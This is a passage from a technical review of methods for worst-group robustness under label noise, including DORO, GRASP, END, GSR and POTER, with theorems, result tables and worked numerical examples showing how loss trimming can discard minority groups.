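This is the ideal case, because every mislabeled example has a higher loss than every minority example and ε equals the share of wrong labels. With ε = 0.02, ten mislabeled examples would remain and receive 20% of the weight. If ε were larger than the share of wrong labels, or if some minority examples had losses above 3.0, DORO would trim some minority examples.

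### What the theorems promise

Zhai and colleagues prove three main results about DORO. They assume that Huber's model holds with the chosen ε, that losses are never negative, and that the loss has a bounded moment on the clean data. The simplest such condition is that the average squared loss is at most σ². The outliers can have any losses.

The first theorem concerns the model θ̂ with the lowest CVaR-DORO risk on the contaminated data. On the clean data, its CVaR exceeds the best achievable CVaR by at most

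(2σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε))

The proof has four steps:

1. The true clean distribution P is one of the candidates P′, so the DORO risk of any model is at most its CVaR on P.
2. Every candidate P′ overlaps heavily with P. At most a share ε/(1 − ε) of its probability lies elsewhere.
3. Moving that little probability can't change CVaR by more than the amount above, because the bound on the squared loss limits how much of the average can come from a few extreme losses.
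4. The CVaR of θ̂ on P is therefore at most its DORO risk plus that amount. Since θ̂ has the lowest DORO risk of all models, this is at most the best achievable CVaR on P plus the same amount.

If higher moments are also bounded, the gap shrinks faster as ε decreases. With a bounded fourth moment, the gap is proportional to ε^(3/4) for CVaR but only to ε^(1/4) for χ²-DRO.

The second theorem shows that no other method could do better by more than a constant factor. The argument depends on the difficulty of telling a minority from outliers. Suppose α is 0.05 and there are only two models to choose from. Model A has a loss of 0 on 97% of the training data and 10 on the other 3%, and model B has a loss of 3 on everything.

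If the 3% are real members of the population, A has a CVaR of 6 and B has a CVaR of 3, so B is better. If the 3% are outliers, A has a CVaR of 0 on the clean data and B has a CVaR of 3, so A is better. The training data are identical in both cases, so whichever model a method picks, its CVaR is 3 higher than the better model's in one of them. The bound on the moments matters because it limits how high the losses of genuine examples can be, and therefore how much worse the wrong choice can be.

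The third theorem bounds the worst-group risk directly, for any model and for groups with a share of at least α:

R_max(θ; P) ≤ max{ 3·CVaR-DORO(θ), (3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε)) }

Without outliers, CVaR itself was an upper bound. With outliers, the bound is three times as large, and it can't fall below the second term however well the model does. For the smallest group in CelebA, α is about 0.008, so with ε = 0.005 the second term is about 27σ.

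That guarantee is weaker than a bound that holds for any model. The average squared loss over the whole population is at most σ², so a group with a share α can't have an average loss above σ/√α. For α = 0.008 this is 11σ, below the theorem's 27σ. In general, the theorem improves on this bound only if the smallest group is more than about nine times as large as the trimmed share ε. For CelebA's smallest group, ε would have to be below 0.1%. Setting α to 0.2, as in the best CVaR-DORO runs, reduces the second term to 1.1σ, but then the theorem covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the data.

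The theorems also concern the exact minimum over the whole training distribution, whereas the algorithm takes gradient steps on small batches. Zhai and colleagues say that finding the true minimum is generally difficult for neural networks. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas object that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean.

### Results on three datasets

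Zhai and colleagues compared ERM, the two DRO methods and their DORO versions on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. They used a small two-layer network, a ResNet-18 and BERT, which are now old models. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals from ten runs (five on CivilComments).

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
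| ERM | 69.3 ± 0.2 / 68.8 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 0.4 / 53.9 ± 2.0 | 92.0 ± 0.2 / 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.5 ± 0.3 / 68.2 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 1.3 / 66.4 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 0.8 / 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 ± 0.1 / 69.1 ± 0.1 | 92.9 ± 0.5 / 72.2 ± 3.1 | 90.5 ± 0.7 / 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.9 ± 0.4 / 67.3 ± 0.6 | 83.9 ± 1.4 / 67.8 ± 3.2 | 90.1 ± 0.9 / 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| χ²-DORO | 69.6 ± 0.2 / 69.2 ± 0.1 | 82.2 ± 1.2 / 68.3 ± 1.8 | 90.1 ± 1.1 / 67.2 ± 2.5 |

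Trimming raised the mean worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons between a DRO method and its DORO version. The clearest useful gain is for CVaR on CelebA, from 66.4% to 72.2%, though the two intervals nearly overlap. CVaR-DORO also recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost.

The worst-group intervals overlap in three of the six comparisons, those for χ²-DRO on CelebA and both methods on CivilComments. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the χ² gain on CelebA is only 0.6 points, with intervals of about ±2 and ±3 points. In Zhai and colleagues' table, the average accuracy of χ²-DRO on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, although they write that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-case accuracy.

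On COMPAS, trimming undid the harm DRO had done but added little more. Both DORO versions beat ordinary training by less than half a point on the worst group, and they needed ε = 0.2 to do so, with α = 0.5. With those settings, training ignores the fifth of cases with the highest losses and the two fifths with the lowest, and learns from the rest. It seems unlikely that a fifth of COMPAS is corrupted, so many of the ignored high-loss cases are probably ambiguous rather than wrong.

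Trimming reduced the epoch-to-epoch variation in average accuracy much more than in worst-group accuracy. The table extends the earlier standard deviations across epochs on CelebA, in percentage points, to the DORO methods with ε = 0.01.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| χ²-DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
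| χ²-DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

Worst-group accuracy still varied about twice as much under CVaR-DORO as under ERM, so it mattered a great deal which epoch's model the researchers kept.

### How much of the gain comes from trimming

Zhai and colleagues tuned CVaR and CVaR-DORO separately on CelebA, so the two methods differ in α as well as in trimming. CVaR did best with α = 0.1 and CVaR-DORO with α = 0.2. With α = 0.2 for both methods, CVaR reached only 49.9% worst-group accuracy, less than ERM, and trimming 0.5% of each batch raised that by 22 points.

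That is a surprisingly large effect for dropping two photographs out of 400. The same trimming raised χ²-DRO's worst-group accuracy at α = 0.2 only from 63.4% to 65.4%. Trimming should help χ²-DRO more than CVaR, because χ²-DRO's weights keep growing with the loss, which should make outliers more harmful. The average accuracies suggest that something else differed between the two CVaR runs. Plain CVaR's average accuracy at α = 0.2 was 95.5%, slightly above ERM's, and it may have learned much the same classifier as ERM. Trimming may have moved training to a different solution as well as removing harmful examples.

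The best values of the tail fraction α are also hard to reconcile with the theory. In a separate test, Zhai and colleagues held ε at 0.01 and varied α. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for both DORO methods peaked at α = 0.25 and was lower at 0.3, while average accuracy mostly rose with α. The best α was roughly 30 times the share of the smallest group, blond men.

With a tail that large, CVaR-DORO can't concentrate on the smallest group. At α = 0.2, no photograph gets more than about five times its ordinary weight. Even if every photograph of a blond man were always in the tail, these photographs would together have only about 4% of the total weight. Most of the training signal comes from photographs of other people whose hair color the model predicts poorly, and performance on blond men improves to the extent that the same features help classify them.

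### Choosing α, ε and the final model

DORO trains without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues chose its hyperparameters and checkpoints in ways that require such labels. They searched a grid for the α and ε that gave the best worst-group accuracy, and from each run they kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on a group-labeled validation set.

To see how much this matters, they also chose the epoch in three ways that need no group labels: by the highest average accuracy, the lowest CVaR or the lowest CVaR-DORO risk on the validation data. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on CelebA, in percent, with α = 0.2 and, for the DORO methods, ε = 0.005.

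| Method | Group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

CVaR-DORO loses at least 27 points of worst-group accuracy when the epoch is chosen without group labels, which is more than its whole advantage over ERM. The epoch that does best on its own objective is a poor one for the worst group, with an accuracy of 41.3%. The DORO risk guarantees a low worst-group risk only if it is low enough and the groups are large enough, and neither condition seems to hold on CelebA.

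This problem may have no general solution. Zhai and colleagues conclude from Hu, Niu and colleagues' theorem about the error rate that, for any method of choosing a model without group labels, there is some set of groups on which the method does no better than choosing by average accuracy. A better rule would have to assume something about the groups.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues got more encouraging results when they extended the combination of trimming and CVaR to survival analysis, which predicts how long patients will live. The standard loss in survival analysis compares each patient with all the others still alive at the time, so dropping one patient changes the losses of many. Their method therefore adjusts the weights gradually instead of sorting the losses. When the loss is a simple sum over examples, the method reduces to CVaR-DORO.

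The first experiment used 3,000 simulated patients, with 90% in one group, 8% in another and 2% outliers. Performance was measured by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An ordinary survival model had a worst-group C-index of about 0.55. With α = 0.1 and no trimming, the results swung widely during training. Trimming with ε = 0.05 stabilized them and gave a worst-group C-index of about 0.70, even though ε was more than twice the true share of outliers and α was close to the minority's share.

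On real data, Kim and colleagues chose the settings by the average loss in the tail of the validation data, without group labels. They corrupted the survival times of the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk and measured accuracy on four clinical subgroups. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the linear version of their method had a worst-group C-index of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for χ²-DRO, 0.56 for a survival model designed to resist outliers and 0.50 for a standard survival model. On another dataset, FLC, the scores in the same order were 0.63, 0.63, 0.61 and 0.62, with standard deviations of about 0.04, so the methods were practically indistinguishable.

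## Telling noise from minorities by something other than loss

DRO and loss trimming both rank examples by loss, so neither can distinguish a minority example from a mislabeled one when both have the same loss. Other methods use a second signal, such as where an example lies among its neighbors or how the model responds to a blurred copy of it. Some also need clean labels or group labels, which the user may not have.

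### Position among neighbors

The layers before a network's last layer turn each input into a list of numbers, called the input's features. Similar inputs usually have similar features, so the features of a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird should be close to those of other landbirds.

Chen and colleagues used this idea to prune JTT's error set. They calculated the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features in each recorded class, and then each example's Mahalanobis distance from its class mean:

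M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the class varies little. Misclassified examples beyond a cut-off lose their extra weight but stay in the training data.

The method removed 2,077 examples from the error set on FEVER and 1,821 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from JTT's 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (50.5% and 50.2%), although average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. Chen and colleagues checked samples of 100 examples by hand. They found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and one among the other examples on FEVER, and ten among the outliers and four among the others on MultiNLI.

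The outliers contained more errors than the rest, but at least three quarters of the outliers checked had acceptable labels. Pruning helps only if mislabeled examples lie farther from the class mean than minority examples do. The majority largely determines that mean, so a minority can be far from it too. On FEVER, nearly all the pruned examples came from the class "supports", which contains the worst group (supported claims with a negation word).

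Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels by replacing each held-out example's label with the majority vote of the k examples with the most similar features. RAD or SELF then retrains the last layer on the corrected labels. A majority example whose label has been corrected no longer enters the error set because of label noise.

Suppose all the neighbors truly belong to the same class, and random noise has flipped 30% of their labels. A majority vote is wrong 16% of the time with five neighbors and 5% of the time with fifteen. Adding neighbors helps until the vote includes other classes. On colored digits, where each class forms several small clusters, Stromberg and colleagues had to use fewer neighbors than on photographs.

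At 30% noise, the vote raised RAD's worst-group accuracy from zero to 79.5% on CelebA and from 54.4% to 78.6% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, RAD gained 67 points, and SELF rose from almost zero to 82.4%, though with a standard deviation of 10 points across runs.

The vote helps a minority example only if most of its neighbors share its true class. A waterbird on land whose neighbors are mostly landbirds on land would lose its correct label. This was unlikely in the experiments because the original network was trained on clean labels and the held-out Waterbirds images split each type of bird evenly between backgrounds. The method did much worse when Jo and colleagues used an original network trained on noisy labels. The errors must also be scattered, because if annotators mislabel most of a small group, the vote favors the wrong label.

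### Clusters of gradients

An example's gradient shows how to change the model to fit that example better. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* that fitting members of the same minority group requires similar changes, while fitting each outlier requires a different one. Minority groups should therefore form clusters of gradients, and outliers should be isolated points.

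Logistic regression shows why gradients might work better than features. If the model gives an example with features x and recorded label y (0 or 1) a probability p of belonging to class 1, its gradient is

(p − y) · (x, 1)

For a correctly classified example, p is close to y and the gradient is close to zero. The majority's gradients therefore form one cluster, even if its original features form several. The gradients of misclassified examples keep almost the full size of their features.

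Their method, GRASP, has four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM and compute the gradient for every training example.
2. Within each recorded class, measure the angles between the gradients after subtracting their mean.
3. Run DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as outliers.
4. Discard the outliers and run Group DRO with the clusters as groups.

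GRASP needs no group labels, even for tuning, because its clusters also serve as groups in the validation data. Zeng and colleagues compared the clusters with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. On Waterbirds, clustering gradients scored 0.75 and clustering features in the same way scored 0.04. The difference was smaller on CivilComments (0.26 and 0.21).

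GRASP found better clusters but still had lower worst-group accuracy than Group DRO trained with the true groups. On clean Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.8% for ERM, 68.5% for GRASP and 86.7% for Group DRO. DORO, which Zeng and colleagues also tuned without group labels, reached 58.9%.

Zeng and colleagues tested GRASP on noisy photographs by flipping 2% of the Waterbirds labels and distorting another 3% of the images. They report a worst-group accuracy of 67.98% and an average accuracy of 90.04% on both this dataset and CivilComments. At least one of these identical pairs is probably a copying error, so neither result is reliable. On a synthetic dataset with 5% of labels flipped, GRASP had a worst-group accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 53.3% for ERM.

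Random label flips also fit the premise less well than damaged images do. Flipping 2% of the labels relabels about 70 landbirds on land as waterbirds. These images look alike, and the model predicts landbird for all of them, contrary to their recorded label, so their gradients should be similar. They could form a cluster larger than the 56 real waterbirds on land. GRASP would then treat them as a minority group and give them extra weight.

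### How the model behaves on an example

Some measures of a model's behavior, such as the entropy of its prediction, don't use the recorded label. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, is high when the model is unsure and low when it is confident. Oh and colleagues use it in END (entropy-based debiasing). END trains a first model to resist label noise, selects the examples whose predictions are uncertain rather than examples it misclassifies, and gives the selected examples more weight when training a second model.

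If a landbird is mislabeled as a waterbird and the first model correctly classifies it as a landbird with 95% confidence, its loss is 3.0 but its entropy is only 0.20. If the model gives a real waterbird on land a 40% probability of being a waterbird, that example has a lower loss, 0.9, but a higher entropy, 0.67. Ranking by entropy therefore puts the minority example first.

Entropy separates minority examples from mislabeled ones only if the model is unsure about the minority, and a strong spurious correlation can make it confidently wrong. If the model is 95% confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird, that example has the same loss and entropy as a mislabeled landbird it classifies with the same confidence. Ambiguous examples also have high entropy, and giving them extra weight doesn't help.

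In Oh and colleagues' experiments, END's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.8% with clean labels to 81.8% at 30% noise on Waterbirds, and from 82.6% to 77.8% on CelebA. Stromberg and colleagues say that this robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean data. With clean labels in Oh and colleagues' experiments, END scored only 1.8 points below JTT on Waterbirds and no lower on CelebA, but newer methods do better on clean data. END also trains the whole network twice and uses group labels on the validation set for tuning.

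Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, studies a model that has fitted all its training data, so loss no longer separates minority from majority examples. The idea is that the model classifies majority examples by a shared rule but has memorized minority examples individually, which makes its predictions on them fragile. Kumar blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, enough to destroy fine detail but keep the general layout.

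On Waterbirds, the prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images, 169 of them minority examples, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network with equal weight on all four sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure with true groups reached 85.8%.

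This procedure uses no group labels, but the evidence is one run on one dataset, without added noise. Kumar argues that false alarms do little harm because they put extra weight on majority images. That is reasonable if those images are correctly labeled. However, the test detects memorization, and a network that has fitted all its training labels has memorized the mislabeled images as well as the minority ones, so blurring should change its predictions on both. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong and the blur changed the prediction for 70% of those images, the test would flag about 335 mislabeled images, twice the number of minority images it found.

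### Limits on what can gain weight together

Another way to protect DRO from noise is to weight groups of examples instead of single examples. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues fit a topic model, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, and apply CVaR to topics instead of single texts. A garbled review can gain weight only if its whole topic does, and the other reviews in the topic dilute its high loss.

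In the main experiment, models trained on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews were tested on reviews alone. Topic CVaR lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. The method needs no group labels, but the topics must roughly match the groups. If a dialect's speakers write about every topic, weighting topics cannot single them out. The noise must also be spread across topics, since a topic of mostly garbled text would still receive extra weight.

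Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid fixed topics. They let the distribution of inputs shift but hold the relationship between inputs and labels fixed. The objective is

sup over Q of E[E(ℓ | x)], with x drawn from Q

where Q gives no input more than 1/α times its ordinary weight. The inner average is the expected loss for an input x over all the labels it might have. The method is therefore CVaR of the expected loss, not of the loss on each recorded label.

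The ten lookalike landbirds, one of them mislabeled as a waterbird, have the same inputs, so they must all have the same weight. The mislabeled bird therefore keeps its 10% share, and the best prediction stays at a 10% probability of waterbird, whereas ordinary CVaR raised it to 50%.

Real photographs don't come in identical sets of ten, so the method has to estimate the expected loss from similar inputs. This works only if the expected loss changes gradually between similar inputs, and it becomes harder as the inputs get more complex. If the estimate can change sharply between neighbors, it follows the individual losses and the method reduces to CVaR. Inputs whose labels are often wrong or ambiguous still have a high expected loss, so the method can give them extra weight even when no model could do better on them.

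### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, by Agarwal and Zhang (2022), deals with this unavoidable loss. Instead of the worst loss, it minimizes the worst regret:

sup over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(θ)] − min over θ′ of E_Q[ℓ(θ′)] }

The second term is the loss of the best model for that particular distribution, so regret counts only what a better model could gain.

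Suppose the labels in one group are coin flips, and the current model's average loss there is 0.69, the lowest any model can achieve. In another group its loss is 0.5, but a better model could reach 0.1. DRO over the two groups concentrates on the first, where no model can do better. Minimax regret concentrates on the second, because regret, the loss minus the lowest achievable loss, is 0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Less extreme random noise has a similar effect. If 20% of a group's labels are flipped, the unavoidable loss is at least 0.50.

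The subtraction fails when Q can pick out individual examples. If Q puts all its weight on the mislabeled ones, the best model for Q predicts their wrong labels and has a loss near zero, so the regret is nearly as high as the loss. Agarwal and Zhang assume that the user supplies a set of possible reweightings, which could be groups or topics. Choosing that set is difficult when the groups are unknown.

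Finding the best model for every reweighting also takes a lot of compute. Oren and colleagues had already used a substitute that takes less. They subtracted the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before, so that topics with unpredictable wording did not look underserved. This works only if the same topics are difficult for both models, and for the same reasons.

### Influence on a trusted set

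A small dataset with reliable labels can show directly whether an example is useful. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, raise an example's weight if it helps the model on such a dataset and lower it if it does harm. Their method, GSR, sets aside 10% of the training data, trains a network on the other 90%, and keeps its features fixed. It then repeats these steps:

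1. Retrain the last layer on the set-aside examples with their current weights.
2. Measure the loss of each group in a trusted target set, and give the groups with high losses more importance.
3. Estimate how the weight of each set-aside example affects those losses.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the losses, and set any negative weight to zero.

Step 3 uses the influence function:

dR_g/dwᵢ = −∇R_g(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

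Here R_g is the loss of group g in the target set, wᵢ is the weight of example zᵢ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If the result is negative, increasing the example's weight lowers the group's loss. Training on a mislabeled landbird moves the last layer towards a mistake that raises the loss on the target set, so the example's weight falls.

H accounts for the last layer changing more easily in some directions than in others. Without H, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.5% instead of 92.9%. Calculating H for a whole network would take far too much computation, so GSR retrains only the last layer.

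Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the set-aside data, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. GSR gave almost all mislabeled minority examples weights near zero. But the network had learned its features from the other 90% of the data, which had no added label noise, and the labels in the target set were clean. The experiment therefore tests whether GSR can choose good examples for the last layer, not whether it can protect a whole network from label noise.

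On Waterbirds, the trusted set was larger than the data it helped to clean. GSR set aside 479 training images and used 600 validation images as the target, plus the remaining validation images for tuning. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer directly on group-balanced validation images, also reached 92.9% with clean labels. Noise in the 479 images couldn't affect DFR, because it doesn't use them to retrain the last layer. GSR did better than DFR on MultiNLI (78.5% versus 74.7%), so reweighting can help, but Qiao and colleagues didn't compare the two under noise.

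### Reweighting by optimal transport

Jo and colleagues compare training examples with trusted ones before any training on the task. Their method, POTER, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. It works as follows:

1. Convert all images into features with a network pretrained on ImageNet. For text, use BERT.
2. Build a reference set from validation examples with group labels. In Waterbirds, this set contains the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land.
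3. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples onto the reference examples. The cost of a move is the squared distance between their features.
4. Calculate a potential fᵢ for each training example, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight.
5. Give each example a weight proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal.
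6. Give the classes equal total weight, cap the largest weights, and train the network once with the result.

The potentials come from the dual of the transport problem. If every training example in a class has mass 1/n and every reference example has mass 1/m, the dual maximizes

(1/n) Σ fᵢ + (1/m) Σ gⱼ, subject to fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving example i to reference example j, and gⱼ is the potential of the reference example.

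In the simplest case, all reference examples in a class have the same features, and the potential is the squared distance to that point, up to a constant. Suppose the squared distance is 1 for a minority example, 4 for a majority example and 6 for a mislabeled one. With τ = 2, the minority example gets 4.5 times the weight of the majority example and 12 times that of the mislabeled one. Unlike a rule based on loss, this weighting can put the minority example above both of the others.

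When there are many reference examples, the training examples compete for them. A crowded region of training data has more mass than the nearby reference examples can match, so its potentials rise. To test whether this competition matters, Jo and colleagues used the distance to the nearest reference examples instead. Worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds was 76.7% with this distance and 90.9% with POTER. POTER's average weights gave waterbirds on land about 12% of the total weight, although they are 1.2% of the images.

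POTER works only if the pretrained features capture both the class and whatever sets the minority apart. A mislabeled example must also lie farther from the reference examples of its recorded class than a genuine minority example does. The theory covers only how POTER calculates the weights and doesn't guarantee the trained model's performance.

### POTER under uniform noise

Jo and colleagues flipped labels throughout the training data but kept the validation labels clean. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. kNN-RAD is RAD with the neighbors' vote, and the END figures come from Oh and colleagues' experiments.

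| Dataset | Method | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Waterbirds | kNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |
| CelebA | kNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

POTER kept most of its accuracy in settings where the older loss-based methods did not. Its lead over END is less certain, because the two are practically equal on CelebA at 30% noise and END lost less accuracy between clean and noisy labels on both datasets. On CivilComments, POTER's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 63.1%, which is close to AFR's 63.3% at 30% noise.

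For the uniform-noise runs, Jo and colleagues used a different reference set from the one in the steps above, with equal numbers of majority and minority examples within each class. A likely reason is that a landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird shares its background with real waterbirds on land. If those were the only reference examples for the waterbird class, the mislabeled landbird might match them better than a real waterbird on water would. A user who doesn't know what kind of noise the data contain would have to try both reference sets and compare them on clean validation data.

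These noise experiments also omit a comparison with DFR, which could retrain the last layer directly on POTER's clean validation images. The results therefore don't show whether optimal transport is the best use of those images.

### Noise confined to minority groups

Uniform noise leaves most labels in every group correct. Jo and colleagues also tested a harder case, flipping labels only in the minority groups (both of them in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA). The noise rate is the share of labels they flipped within those groups, and the table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

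| Dataset | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kNN-RAD | 88.1 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| CelebA | kNN-RAD | 79.4 | 76.9 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.6 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 84.8 |

Even the highest rate affects few labels overall, so an estimate of the overall noise rate would not reveal the damage. Flipping 60% of the minority labels changes about 144 images in Waterbirds, or 3% of the training set, and about 830 in CelebA, or 0.5%.

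Relabeling examples by a vote of their nearest neighbors fails at high noise because a minority example's nearest neighbors often come from its own group. Once half of those neighbors are mislabeled, the vote spreads the error to correctly labeled examples. On Waterbirds, kNN-RAD's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 17.9% as noise rose from 40% to 50%, about the point where wrong labels become the majority in such a vote.

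POTER has an advantage against this kind of noise. A waterbird on land mislabeled as a landbird enters the landbird class, where the reference examples are landbirds on water. It differs from them in both bird and background, so it should get a low weight. At 60% noise, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land still have the correct label, but these match the reference examples of their own class, so POTER can still give them high weights.

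The clean reference set makes this possible, because no one could tell from the training labels alone that the 22 are right and the other 34 are wrong. Jo and colleagues compared POTER only with kNN-RAD in this experiment, so the results don't show how ERM, END or DORO would do.

### Which labels GSR and POTER need

Neither method needs group labels for the training data, and both tolerate wrong class labels in at least part of it. In their standard forms, however, both set the training weights using validation data with group labels and clean class labels. They therefore rely on group labels more than JTT does, which uses them only for tuning.

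GSR uses half of the validation set as the target set that determines the weights, and the other half to select the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy. Qiao and colleagues found that using the same examples for both purposes leads to overfitting. POTER takes its reference set from the validation data and also uses worst-group accuracy on that data to choose the sharpness of the weights, the cap and the final model.

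On Waterbirds with clean training labels, POTER still reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the usual reference set, about 60 images, and all other settings unchanged. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, worst-group accuracy was 82.5%, even though about 60% of the reference images labeled as waterbirds then showed landbirds.

A version of POTER without any group labels used the whole validation set as the reference and average validation accuracy for tuning, and it reached 89.3%. But this version benefits from the way Waterbirds was built. The validation set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water, so moving the training data towards it raises the weight of the minorities. In CelebA, men make up about 6% of the blond photographs in both the training and the validation set. A reference set with those proportions would do little to increase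 the weight POTER gives to blond men.

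## Whether the fixes discard genuine minorities

Loss trimming faces an obvious objection:

1. Trimming removes the examples with the highest losses.
2. Minority examples have high losses.
3. Therefore trimming removes minority examples.

Trimming the highest-loss examples doesn't necessarily discard the minority, because minority examples can have high losses without having the highest. Whether they are discarded depends on how much of the data trimming removes and which other examples have even higher losses.

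### How much trimming a minority survives

Let π be the minority's share of the data, and let o be the share of examples with higher losses than the minority's. If all minority examples have about the same loss, trimming the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses removes none of the minority when ε is at most o, part of it when ε is between o and o + π, and all of it once ε reaches o + π. Whatever the order of the losses, trimming removes at most a fraction ε/π of the minority.

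The dataset has 1,000 examples: 30 mislabeled ones with a loss of 3.0 each, 50 from the minority with a loss of 1.0 each, and 920 from the majority with a loss of 0.1 each. So o is 0.03 and π is 0.05. The table shows how CVaR-DORO treats them at α = 0.05.

| ε | Minority examples trimmed | Minority's share of the weight | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain CVaR) | 0 of 50 | 40% | 2.2 |
| 0.03 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 1.0 |
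| 0.06 | 30 of 50 | 43% | 0.48 |
| 0.08 | 50 of 50 | 0% | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.06, twice the share of wrong labels, trimming removes 30 of the 50 minority examples. The remaining 20 get 43% of the weight, slightly more than all 50 got without trimming, when most of the weight went to mislabeled examples. Moderate overtrimming can therefore be better for a minority than no trimming. In real data, however, losses differ within a group, and trimming would remove the members for which the model performs worst.

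At ε = 0.08, training no longer uses the minority at all. The objective is 0.1, which looks excellent, but the minority's average loss is still 1.0 and could rise to 2.0 without changing the objective. This doesn't contradict the worst-group bound of Zhai and colleagues, because the bound's second term is at least 4.4 here, too high to guarantee anything useful.

The tail fraction α determines how much weight the remaining minority examples get. At ε = 0.06, 20 remain, and they get all the weight when α = 0.02 but only 11% when α = 0.2. If trimming removes the whole group, no choice of α can give it any weight.

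### The same losses with the identities swapped

Suppose instead that the 30 examples with a loss of 3.0 are correctly labeled members of a minority, and the 50 with a loss of 1.0 are mislabeled. Trimming with ε = 0.03 now removes the entire minority, and CVaR puts all its weight on mislabeled examples. The objective is still 1.0, but the minority's loss is 3.0. Plain CVaR would give the minority 60% of the weight.

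Even with ε set to the true noise share, now 0.05, trimming removes the 30 minority examples first, then 20 of the mislabeled ones.

A method that uses only losses must treat both datasets the same way, so it must be wrong about at least one. Zhai and colleagues use the same idea to prove the limit on what any method can achieve.

In real data, some genuine minority examples can have higher losses than mislabeled examples while others have lower losses. Based on the logits from Ghaznavi and colleagues, a photograph of a typical blond woman in CelebA would have a loss of about 6.4 if its label were flipped. If the scores follow bell curves, about 24% of correctly labeled blond men have a higher loss than that. Trimming examples from the highest loss down would therefore remove these men before it reached the typical mislabeled woman.

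Telling the two cases apart requires a further assumption. One option is to limit how badly the model can do on genuine examples, as the DORO theorems do by assuming a bound on the average squared loss. The root mean square loss on the clean data is 0.25 in the original dataset and 0.54 in the swapped one, so a user who knew that it was below 0.5 could rule out the swap. But nobody knows this about a group they can't identify, and assuming it comes close to assuming that the model doesn't do very badly on any group.

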